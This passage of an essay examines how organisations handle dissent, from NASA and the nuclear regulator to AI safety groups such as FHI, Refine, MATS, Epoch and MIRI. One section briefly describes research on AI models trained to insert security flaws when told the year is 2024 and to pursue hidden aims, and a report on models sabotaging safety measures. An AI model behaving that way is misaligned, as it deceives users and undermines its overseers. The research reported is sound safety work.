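NASA rebuilt its process for handling dissent after the *Columbia* accident. It created a central group of engineers who could investigate other programmes' problems, and gave engineering and safety staff a chain of authority separate from that of project managers. Under its current rules, people can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and file a formal dissent, which goes to a higher level of management and can reach the head of the agency.

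In June 2006, unlike in 1986, dissent at NASA reached the person responsible for the launch decision, and he had to answer it in public. The chief engineer and the head of safety both said that the shuttle *Discovery* should not fly until engineers had dealt with more of the foam on its fuel tank. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them, explaining that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. *Discovery* flew safely in July, but that doesn't prove Griffin right, since most flights with a serious fault also came home.

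The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, has had a formal process for "differing professional opinions" since 1980. An employee explains a disagreement in writing, and a panel that normally includes someone the employee proposed reviews it. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. The commission added a quicker procedure in 2006 for staff who don't want to sign off on a document. Employees typically file only a handful of differing opinions a year.

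Dissent at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had varying outcomes. In the 1990s Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the commission, argued that it was underestimating the danger from cracked tubes in reactors' steam generators. In 2001, roughly a decade after he first raised his concerns, an expert advisory committee found merit in several of them. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that newly understood earthquake faults meant the plant was operating outside the terms of its licence. The commission rejected his case the next year and again on appeal.

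Two cases can't show how often the process reaches the right answer. The success rate of dissents wouldn't show it either, because a low rate might mean that managers are stubborn or that most objections are weak. Some employees who used these procedures have told the commission's surveyors that it hurt their careers. Boisjoly also said that colleagues shunned him after he testified about *Challenger*, and he left the company. If objecting is that risky, a group will hear mainly from people who are unusually brave or have little to lose, and neither quality has much to do with being right.

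### Teams that test an AI company's claims

The leading AI companies, like NASA in the 1980s, want to launch and also judge whether launching is safe. They are subject to fewer outside rules than a nuclear plant, and they are racing one another. Some have nevertheless created jobs for people who look for faults in their safety work.

In January 2024, Anthropic announced an alignment stress-testing team, led by Evan Hubinger, to look for ways the company's methods for aligning and evaluating its models could fail. In an early experiment, Hubinger and his colleagues trained models to write sound code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Anthropic published the result even though it was inconvenient for the company, which relied on such training.

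Anthropic has also run a test similar to the planted-error test that would suit the dam team's finalists. In 2025 its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover what it was. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not. Such exercises let a company measure whether its critics can find a fault, which neither the CIA nor Israeli intelligence could easily do.

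The stress-testers are still insiders who chose to join a company that builds powerful AI and were selected by it. A person who thinks that nobody should build such systems is unlikely to apply, so the team can be very good at attacking the company's methods and still share its most basic premise, that building these systems is acceptable.

Outside reviewers can fill part of this gap. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work or its safety measures, and judged this risk very low but not negligible. It released two reviews with the report, one by the stress-testing team and one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Both groups broadly accepted the level of risk but criticised some of the reasoning and evidence behind it. Such reviews are more informative than simple approval because readers can see which arguments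 the reviewers distrusted.

Team B's problem was that its sponsors wanted critics who would disagree. A company that picks its own reviewers instead has an interest in finding ones who will disagree politely and about details. The reviewers also depend on the company for access to its models. In 1978 the senators advised appointing panels with a broad range of views and supervising them more strictly. Ideally, someone other than the company would choose at least some of its reviewers.

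### Leaving, and being free to say why

Staff who lose an internal argument can resign and make their case in public, but until 2024 employees leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, left in April 2024 and declined to sign. He expected to lose equity that he estimated at about 85% of his family's wealth.

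The news site Vox revealed the terms that May. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. The company said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It removed the clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from their promises not to disparage it. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and told the people who had signed them that they were free to raise safety concerns.

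Terms that bar former employees from criticising a company harm the people who sign them and make it harder for outsiders to judge how seriously the company takes safety. Few complaints from former employees are some evidence that it does if they are free to speak, but almost none if they are not. Such terms also make it harder to recruit contrarians, who have more reason than most candidates to expect that the job will end in a disagreement.

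Jan Leike resigned as joint leader of OpenAI's team for aligning highly capable AI the week before the company dropped its terms. He had been arguing inside the company for more attention to safety, and he wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic. His departure fits the attrition stage of Schneider's model, but one well-known case doesn't show that dissenters leave AI companies faster than other staff.

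California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has given some of these employees legal protection since January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing staff who assess or manage serious safety risks if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone in the company with power to investigate. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who has used it. They must generally brief their directors and senior officers every quarter.

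The internal channel addresses the fault that the *Challenger* commission found, because it makes it harder for a middle manager to keep a warning from the people at the top. But the law is for employees who know about a specific danger. It would help an engineer who found that a company had hidden a failed safety test much more than a contrarian who thinks everyone has misunderstood what the tests measure, because the contrarian has an argument but no specific danger to report. Employees whose jobs don't involve safety risks also fall outside these protections, though other whistleblower laws may cover them.

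### Pressure to sound optimistic

Legal protection doesn't prevent informal pressure. In January 2026 Shlegeris and Greenblatt argued in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that staff at safety-minded AI companies can feel pressure to sound optimistic. Both work at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, so they are informed outside critics, but they were giving an impression rather than a measurement. Greenblatt puts the chance that misaligned AI systems will take over at about 35%, so he would find many people too optimistic even if they were saying exactly what they think.

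The claim is plausible because safety-minded staff who believe their company is more careful than its rivals may keep quiet for fear that criticism will help those rivals. The studies of loyal dissenters found that people who identify with a group may challenge it for its own good, but here the same loyalty could make them hold back.

Companies' public statements, however, give employees some reason to think that pessimism about AI in general is acceptable. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that AI safety might turn out to be unsolvable, and that in that case its job would be to sound the alarm. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". But NASA's managers also knew that spaceflight was dangerous, and general pessimism about a technology is easier to express than doubts about a safety case that a colleague has to finish within days.

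An AI company could measure the pressure on its safety staff to keep doubts to themselves by asking them all how likely a new model is to cause serious harm. Half of them, chosen at random, would sign their answers, and the other half would reply anonymously. If the signed answers averaged 5% and the anonymous ones 15%, managers would know that their staff had doubts they weren't voicing, and that there was a good deal to learn from existing staff before hiring anyone new.

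## Alignment groups that recruited for unusual or opposing views

Several groups working on AI alignment and related risks have deliberately recruited people whose ideas or backgrounds others found odd, and some have published accounts of the results. The recruits worked together for weeks or years, so these accounts are more relevant to the dam team's decision than the laboratory experiments are. However, most come from the people who ran the groups.

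### Eccentrics at Oxford

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including how it might wipe itself out. AI became one of its main subjects after 2010. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom wanted very clever people willing to work on questions with no settled method.

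One of his first recruits was the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, who later wrote the institute's final report. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) lists "tolerance for eccentrics" among FHI's defining features. FHI gave little weight to credentials, mainstream acceptance or staying within one's discipline. Researchers didn't have to teach, and most meetings were about ideas rather than planning.

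FHI offered contracts of two or three years because firing people is basically impossible at Oxford. Sandberg says this let it take a chance on people who might not work out, and he estimates that it offered about 30% of them an extension. Short contracts make such hires much cheaper. Suppose a group hires ten people who each have a 30% chance of working out. If the posts are permanent, it may pay the roughly seven who don't work out for twenty years each, or 140 years of salary, compared with 21 years of salary under three-year contracts.

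Short contracts are less suitable for a group that wants its recruits to disagree with it. A researcher who hopes for an extension has a reason not to annoy the director, and people with children or mortgages may not apply. The 30% figure doesn't mean that the other 70% did poor work, since a post can end because its funding runs out.

With only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, FHI produced 40 journal papers in its first two years. It helped turn human extinction into an academic subject, published early work on the dangers of AI, and trained people who went on to lead other organisations. Sandberg recalls that people sneered at many of its topics at first, but that these became respectable some years later.

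Sandberg, Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand examined the argument that particle accelerators could not destroy the planet. They pointed out that when a report gives an extremely low chance of disaster, the chance that the report contains a mistake may be much higher. Suppose a report gives a risk of one in a billion, but one in a thousand such reports is seriously flawed, and the chance of disaster in those cases is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure. They concluded that earlier assessments of accelerators were somewhat flawed. The dam team would want someone to make this kind of objection to its own reports.

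Sandberg warns that his report is neither unbiased nor complete. It describes many ideas that caught on and few that turned out to be wrong, so it can't show how often FHI's eccentrics were right. FHI mostly produced ideas and started new fields. It rarely had to decide whether something was safe enough for other people to rely on, so a bad idea usually did it little harm.

FHI's recruits were unusual by Oxford's standards, but some shared Bostrom's interests. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, recounts that Bostrom, Sandberg and another early recruit, the engineer Eric Drexler, had all belonged to the Extropians, an online community devoted to radically improving human bodies and lifespans. Sandberg writes that the university's rules also made it nearly impossible to hire senior people from other disciplines, or anyone without a conventional academic career. The case is therefore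 better evidence about giving like-minded outsiders money and freedom than about adding a dissenter to an orthodox group.

### FHI's quarrel with its host

FHI grew to about 40 staff but never got on with Oxford's philosophy faculty, which housed it. The faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. When FHI closed on 16 April 2024, much of a £13.3 million grant, at the time the largest in the faculty's history, had gone unspent.

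Sandberg blames the faculty's rigid rules and slow decisions. FHI once needed 308 emails to get a small grant into its account after both the funder and the university had approved it. He also blames FHI, which he says put too little effort into university politics, several times misjudged how colleagues would receive its messages, and failed to add enough structure as it grew.

Other insiders were harsher. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative" (quoted in Ough). Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021. He wrote in his resignation letter that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he called black people less intelligent than white people and used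 a racial slur. Oxford suspended him, investigated, and concluded that he was not a racist. According to Bostrom, the university said that it closed FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that the email played no part.

The faculty's side of the story is mostly missing, because its chair declined to speak to Ough and the university answered his detailed questions with a short statement. A comparison with the Global Priorities Institute suggests that FHI's conduct mattered as well as its subject. The institute also studied large questions about the future, belonged to the same faculty, and was still open when FHI closed. Ough calls it less zany and easier for academics to understand. But FHI had also grown larger than the faculty that housed it, which would have strained relations even if all the paperwork had been done.

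Bostrom tried to protect his researchers from administrative distractions, but this also cut FHI off from people whose approval it needed. Its very dedicated administrators couldn't make up for a director who gave the faculty little of his time. A group that hires eccentrics inside a larger organisation should probably also hire someone who enjoys dealing with that organisation, and listen to them.

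### Refine and the search for unusual minds

Refine was a more direct attempt to recruit people who would disagree with the field. Adam Shimi ran it in 2022 at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, to get more researchers into conceptual alignment, the work of figuring out what the alignment problem is and what a solution would look like. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he argued that no existing approach seemed likely to solve the problem, so the field needed many more people working on it from different angles.

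Shimi thought three things prevented this. Newcomers usually learned from an established researcher and absorbed that person's way of seeing the problem along with the facts. Many people also believed, wrongly in his view, that conceptual work required advanced mathematics or knowing everything already written. And people who started alone got almost no feedback, so they became discouraged or drifted away from the problem.

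Refine tried to give newcomers feedback that wasn't tied to a school of thought. Shimi looked first for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", a phrase from the investor Paul Graham, then for access to strange ideas, and third for knowledge of alignment. The five participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on what makes alignment hard. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, discussed them with Shimi, wrote them up, and either developed or dropped them. Shimi acted as a generalist mentor, meant to see the merits and faults of nearly any approach without pushing his own.

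Shimi published the results in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* a few weeks after the programme ended. The target was researchers with radically different agendas of their own, and he scored the programme 0 out of 5 on this. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing approaches. One was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

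He also reported that the participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and got to know many other researchers. Several established researchers told him that the participants had come to understand the problem deeply, although some gave negative feedback. All five participants said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

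Shimi thought the recruiting had gone wrong before he read any applications. He had advertised on websites and chat groups used by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, and by rationalists, an overlapping community interested in clear thinking and AI risk. The people there were alike in many ways, and he saw no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist among them. This is the attraction stage of Schneider's model, where an advertisement for unusual thinkers can still attract only people who already read the same websites as whoever wrote it.

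He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people who generated their own ideas, could bear the strain of independent work and changed their minds when they were wrong. Every participant needed to improve on at least one of the traits he wanted. He wished he had taught them more at the start about existing approaches and their weaknesses. This counts slightly against the theory behind Refine, which was that learning the field's ideas endangers originality. Thoma's model of explorers and extractors also suggests that such teaching is useful, since its explorers helped more when they knew about work unlike their own.

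By the end, Shimi doubted that Refine should train people to invent new agendas. He thought this left the next generation to work out what would actually solve the alignment problem, which made little sense if powerful AI might arrive soon. He preferred to work on his own ideas about how to solve it, and other training programmes had grown since he planned Refine, so he didn't run a second round. Another reason for doubt, which he didn't give, is that an agenda can be radically different and still useless, so a score for originality doesn't measure whether the ideas are right.

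Five people are also too few to judge the method. If each participant had a 30% chance of producing a radically different agenda, there would be a 17% chance that none of them would. If each had a 10% chance, which might still be enough to justify a three-month programme, the chance that none of them would is 59%.

The score may also have come too early, since Shimi was judging people only a few weeks after they had finished the programme, and citation studies suggest that recognition for unusual work comes slowly. Tamsin Leake, one of the five participants, founded a small group called Orthogonal in 2023 to work on a mathematical approach to alignment. Another, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, helped organise ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. Either might have done so without Refine, since some of the participants were already working on alignment when they joined.

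### Learning from a mentor

MATS, a research fellowship for people entering AI safety, has fellows work with an established researcher, usually for 12 weeks. Shimi hoped to avoid this method. By its own count, MATS has trained 446 people in four years. About 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and about 10% have co-founded a company or research group in the field.

Its selection process favours people whose experience fits existing research. For the summer of 2026, about 2,200 people applied and about 120 got offers. According to an analysis of the process by MATS, a language model graded applicants for experimental research on three things:

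score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The research score was first multiplied by 1 if the applicant's experience matched the projects they had applied for, by 0.85 if it was close, and by 0.60 if it was distant. Suppose two applicants each get 80 out of 100 for technical execution and soft skills. One has done excellent research in a distant field and gets 90 for research, which the multiplier cuts to 54. The other has done middling research on AI safety and gets 60. The outsider's final score is 67 and the insider's is 70.

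This may be a sensible way to choose people for a 12-week project, since Hill and colleagues found that researchers' work tends to have less impact the further they move from what they did before. But the dam team's acoustician, with her ten years of whale recordings, would score badly under this rule. A group that wants to hear from outsiders should check whether its scoring rules exclude them.

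Most of the evidence on how MATS helps fellows comes from the fellows themselves. In a 2025 alumni survey, 32 respondents credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV and 24 with giving them professional connections. According to the analysis, successful alumni were more likely to respond.

Mentoring doesn't guarantee that people keep to the programme's aims. An earlier MATS report lists three alumni who were working or interning on making AI more capable, which many people in the field think increases the danger from AI.

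### Recruiting from other disciplines

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) looks for people who study intelligence in nature and society and pairs them with AI safety mentors. It began in 2022 with 20 fellows and 14 mentors. It recruits for what Harrison and Klein call variety, since a biologist may know things that AI researchers don't without rejecting any of their premises.

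The programme has struggled to stay varied. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* after the second round described a move towards more concrete research that the organisers themselves believed in. In 2024 the programme chose more senior fellows, who produced more finished work. One mentor judged a fellow's paper better than about 70% of papers on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. That subject is popular in the field, and the *Retrospective* on 2024 says the organisers plan to balance their research directions better, since diversity is usually the programme's strength. Shimi noted that even PIBBSS had trouble with the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences.

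PIBBSS, like Refine, had to choose between work that others in the field could easily judge and work unlike anything the field was already doing. Funders and mentors can see the value of a good paper on a familiar subject, so organisers who want their programme to survive will tend to favour such papers.

### Thirty people and a lot of whiteboards

AFFINE, a month-long seminar held in 2026, tried to remove the pressure to produce quick results. Its organisers think that funding and status reward such results, so newcomers adopt an existing way of framing alignment before they have understood the problem. They brought together thirty people, most with a scientific or technical background, and did not ask them to write papers. Mentors gave talks and advice, but participants did most of the teaching, using an app to announce which topics they could explain.

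The participants didn't believe that nobody was judging their output, and they kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted and produce it. The organisers eventually told them that they were there to work on ambitious theory and that nobody expected progress within a month. Other groups that want honest dissent may have the same difficulty, because recruits who have spent years being graded won't stop looking for the right answer when a manager says there isn't one.

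A month after the seminar, participants gave it 9.1 out of 10 for whether they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. The organisers wrote that "the numbers don't matter." They admitted many mistakes, including an unclear mission and too much scheduling, and want to introduce the hard problems earlier next time. They had considered it a flaw that some participants wanted to work on policy rather than theory, but changed their minds when these participants said they had found the seminar more useful than policy events.

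### Comparing the programmes

| Programme | People it looked for | Who taught them | Result it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | People suited to existing projects | An established researcher | About 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security |
| PIBBSS | Researchers from other disciplines | Mentors in AI safety | Alumni have founded a research group and joined safety teams |
| Refine | Resourceful people with unusual ideas | One generalist | None of five had a radically different agenda |
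| AFFINE | People drawn to the hardest parts of alignment | Mostly one another | Participants rated it 9.1 out of 10 |

MATS looks far more successful than Refine in this table mainly because the two programmes counted different things. Four of Refine's five participants were working on alignment or helping the field grow when Shimi wrote his report, so Refine would also have scored about 80% by MATS's measure. Shimi reported a failure because he judged Refine against the demanding target he had set.

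MATS lists Simplex, a research group that studies how AI models represent the world, among the organisations its alumni founded, and PIBBSS cites Simplex as evidence of its own good judgement. Both programmes may have helped, but adding up their results would count Simplex twice.

None of the four compared the people it trained with similar people it turned away. Someone who wins one of 120 places from among 2,200 applicants would probably have done well anyway. MATS is large enough to measure its own effect by choosing at random among applicants close to the cut-off, then following both those it admits and those it rejects. If attending doubles the share who start an organisation from 10% to 20%, MATS would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That would take several rounds. It could run a similar lottery among applicants from distant fields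 to learn whether it is right to mark them down.

### Who gives up and who stays

A programme that finds unusual people may not keep them working on unusual problems. Shimi had hoped to produce more researchers like John Wentworth, who argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that the field selects people who avoid its hardest questions. Wentworth compares most of his colleagues to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, though he lost them in the park.

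He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, including things its users can't check. After a few months she understands why this is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to another subject. Bob works on something easier and has results to show, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether those results will matter.

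The effect can be large even if nobody intends it. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year, 60% of those still working on hard problems give up for lack of results, compared with 20% of those on easy ones. After three years, about 3 people are left on hard problems and 26 on easy ones, so the share working on hard problems has fallen from half to about a tenth.

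Wentworth also thinks researchers flinch when they glimpse the central difficulty and can't see where to begin. They turn to a simpler version of the problem and soon find a way to justify it. He adds that an AI company's chief executive who wants to move fast will tend to adopt a safety theory that allows it. This resembles the selection of Team B, whose sponsors chose critics for their conclusions, except that the executive wants reassurance.

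To fix this, he proposes recruiting people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics PhD, because he has seen such people find ways to approach the hard problems. He blames the present situation largely on student effective altruism clubs, which he says supply the field with fairly ordinary science undergraduates. He would also like the recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

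Wentworth assumes that most alignment work misses the important problems and refers readers to other essays for the argument. One reviewer of the essay replied that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows and that much of what he calls searching under the streetlight is sensible, since people should work on problems they can make progress on. Gietelink Oldenziel, whose conference Wentworth had praised, called blanket dismissals of mainstream research unfair and warned that they would make it harder to win support for theory. Adam Shai, a co-founder of Simplex who also disagrees with much of the mainstream, thinks critics should show that their approach works better. Otherwise, he warned, they may settle into the role of outsiders who talk about interesting things and never make progress.

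People may also have left the hard theoretical questions for a simpler reason. According to a comment on *The Field of AI Alignment*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which pioneered this kind of theory, in effect declared defeat, and many people concluded that the approach was doomed.

Wentworth's account of who stays is plausible whether or not he is right about which problems matter. But the same process also removes people whose ideas are hopeless, and a funder can't easily tell whether someone with no results after two years is one of them. Alice did learn why the problem was hard, which is useful. A group could ask researchers on long shots to write down what they have ruled out and have a sceptical colleague check it. That record would be a better reason to renew a contract than a list of papers on easier subjects. Sending the physicists off to form a separate community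 seems riskier, because it would separate them from the people best placed to notice their mistakes.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

The people at FHI, Refine and AFFINE mostly agreed that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous. Epoch AI, a research group that measures and forecasts AI progress, also employed people who doubted this. Jaime Sevilla co-founded Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and much of its money came from donors worried about those risks.

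In April 2025 three Epoch AI staff, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, left to start Mechanize. They aimed to enable "the full automation of the economy" and planned to build simulated workplaces in which AI systems could practise people's jobs. They thought full automation would make the world enormously richer and that warnings about AI taking control were overstated.

Many people concerned about AI safety were angry, and some argued that groups like Epoch should be more careful about whom they hire. They accepted that forecasters need colleagues with different views to counter their biases, but thought this works only if colleagues who are less worried about AI don't use what they learn to speed it up. If they did, these critics thought, outsiders would stop speaking freely to forecasters and donors would hesitate to fund them. Their worry resembles the unilateralist's curse,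 since the three could go ahead without anyone else's agreement.

An Epoch employee replied that hiring on this basis would create an intellectual bubble, and that the field would be worse off if it relied only on forecasts by committed advocates of AI safety. Others asked what rule the founders had broken. Nobody had shown that they had misused confidential information or broken a promise, and Barnett had argued for his views in public for years. The people who left OpenAI and then warned the public about it would also have broken a general rule against using knowledge from a job in ways the employer dislikes.

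Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch, said that people there held a range of views and that Epoch needed this range to work out what will happen. He also pointed out that people who disagreed with him had found Epoch's research useful. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of very rapid and dangerous progress, both drew heavily on Epoch's data. This is good evidence that a group with unpopular opinions can do work its opponents trust, at least when the work is measurement that others can check.

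Screening for shared beliefs would have been harder than the critics suggested. Sevilla wrote that he had become more sceptical about AI risk as he learned more. By 2025 he favoured faster AI development on balance, but an interview in 2022 couldn't have revealed an opinion he didn't yet hold. Besiroglu had been associate director since Epoch began, so keeping doubters out of senior posts would have changed its leadership from the start.

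Screening would also exclude useful people. Suppose the group interviews 30 sceptics, three of whom would later do something it considers harmful. If it rejects two of those three but also wrongly rejects a third of the other 27, it loses nine harmless sceptics to stop two harmful ones. That might be worth it for a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, but it is harder to justify for a group that publishes most of what it knows.

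A group that wants to hire for shared values could require every recruit to believe that AI is dangerous, but this would exclude the people most likely to challenge that belief. It could instead require recruits to accept rules about confidential information, outside investments and notice before starting a related business. The geologist could reject the cracking model and still promise not to sell the team's unpublished data. Such rules wouldn't have prevented the founding of Mechanize, since much of what its founders knew was general skill, but donors and colleagues would have known what to expect.

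Others at Epoch besides the three founders held dissenting views. One sympathetic observer described a distinct set of ideas there, including optimism about alignment and the expectation that powerful AI would take a long time to arrive. A critic said that Epoch's staff had reacted to predictions of fast progress with something closer to disgust than curiosity, although Barnett disputed this. If the critic was right, Epoch's staff had developed their own orthodoxy while doubting the wider field's.

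Since the three left, Epoch has continued to publish widely used data on AI progress. Mechanize began by building practice environments for AI systems that write software, and TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that Mechanize was working with Anthropic. Nobody can tell how much Mechanize has sped up AI, or whether its founders would have started a similar company if Epoch had never hired them.

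## Alignment groups built around minority views

Several AI alignment groups formed around an opinion that most experts rejected. The geologist from the dam team could do the same by founding his own group and hiring only people who agreed that dams fail through the rock. Other engineers would call everyone in the group a contrarian, but its members would agree with each other about nearly everything that mattered to their work. Within the group, the contrarian would be a recruit who believed in the cracking model.

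### MIRI's early warnings

The best-documented example is MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He first wanted to create superhuman AI as quickly as possible, but changed his mind after concluding that it would be extremely dangerous unless its makers knew how to give it the right aims. By 2001 the institute was writing about this problem publicly and in depth, when very few others were.

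In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how AI models work, compares their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. GiveWell (2010), which evaluates charities, thought AI carried enormous risks and called it a shame that many people laughed off the subject, but it did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors.

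MIRI deserves a lot of credit for choosing its subject so early, since the leading AI companies now employ alignment researchers of their own. But being right that a problem matters doesn't make a group right about how to solve it. MIRI's best-known prediction, that superhuman AI will probably kill everyone unless the world stops building it, remains untested. Its warnings also had unwanted effects. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm became an early backer. Some alignment researchers now think their field has done more to speed AI up than to make it safe.

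### Karnofsky's objections

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, which he helped to run, still didn't recommend the institute. He imagined that it had designed an all-powerful AI with aims it believed to be safe, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked its reasoning. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure, but it is not absurd. If a plan depends on 100 independent assumptions, each 98% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only 13%.

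Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out a route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. An agent, by contrast, acts by itself to achieve an aim. Yudkowsky thanked him for the critique in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, but didn't think that calling a powerful planning system a tool made it much easier to build safely.

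Karnofsky's hopes for tools have not held up well, since AI companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. A system administrator who commented on his essay had described why this might happen. Whenever one of his programs answered questions reliably, he let it act so that it would stop interrupting him. Karnofsky's point about testing has held up better, because MIRI's researchers later ran into the same difficulty.

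Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, read a draft of the criticism and agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. He also recalled phoning the institute's official advisers when he took over. Most of them told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked them for advice.

### Judging work that few people can judge

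In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Karnofsky ran, assessed the quality of MIRI's research. MIRI was then working mainly on "agent foundations", mathematical theory about how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. MIRI submitted five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part in the review, and a foundation staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research might make AI safer.

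The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with one notable exception. The foundation concluded that the five results together were about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed that the theory was especially unlikely to help if powerful AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's strongest systems. The foundation had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000.

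MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, their verdict is only weak evidence about the quality of the work. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed by poor work 90% of the time and by good work of this unfamiliar kind 70% of the time. Someone who initially thought the work had a 50% chance of being good should lower that only to 44%. But a group whose unusual theory is worthless can offer the same defence. MIRI would have had a stronger defence if it had also named a result that would impress outsiders and a date by which it expected to have one.

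Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand them more deeply. It is also possible that he shared more of MIRI's assumptions, and a funder can't easily tell which explanation is right.

A year later the foundation gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), this was largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, which is about assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove. This work was among the five results in 2016, but none of the outside academics reviewed it then because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked the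 foundation to keep it confidential.

One enthusiastic review is weaker evidence if the funder has asked many people. If ten experts each had a 10% chance of loving a mediocre result, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them would love it. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical on balance, but came to think MIRI had a real chance of producing something extremely valuable.

### Secrecy and a change of strategy

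In November 2018 MIRI announced it would not publish most new results unless it had a particular reason to. It feared its ideas would help others build powerful AI sooner. It also believed its researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to keep asking whether an idea was safe to release.

The policy of withholding research cut MIRI off from the sort of outside review that had just won it $3.75 million, though some research is too dangerous to publish. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the research directions MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. By early 2024 MIRI had put public persuasion and policy work ahead of technical research, and was calling for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for the halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

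MIRI publicly abandoned an approach it had spent years on, which many research groups never manage to do. However, because it had kept the work secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether the ideas were bad or the team had stopped too soon, and they may waste time trying the same things. MIRI also kept its main premise, taking its failure as a sign that alignment is extremely hard, although a team with a poor method would also have failed at an easier problem.

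### A year on a MIRI team

Thomas Kwa worked on a small MIRI research team from September 2022 to September 2023, full time for the first half and part time after that. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) discusses what went wrong and includes the views of three of his teammates. The team first studied the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI system's abilities may suddenly extend to new situations where its good behaviour does not carry over. It then studied the theory of how an ideal agent would think.

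Kwa was disappointed with the results. The team would work on a problem for days or months, decide that it was unsolvable or irrelevant, and drop it having learned very little. Most members had at most 18 months of research experience. Soares, their mentor, met with them for about four hours a day in one week out of every six, but Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week.

Secrecy made feedback even scarcer. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas about AI from the team because those ideas might help people build more powerful systems, and he thought the team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk. Members needed his approval to share anything he had told them. Since they were trying to learn to think as he did, they could hardly tell which ideas were their own, and this discouraged them from sharing any. Kwa thought they should have worked openly until they had impressive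 results, because a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once.

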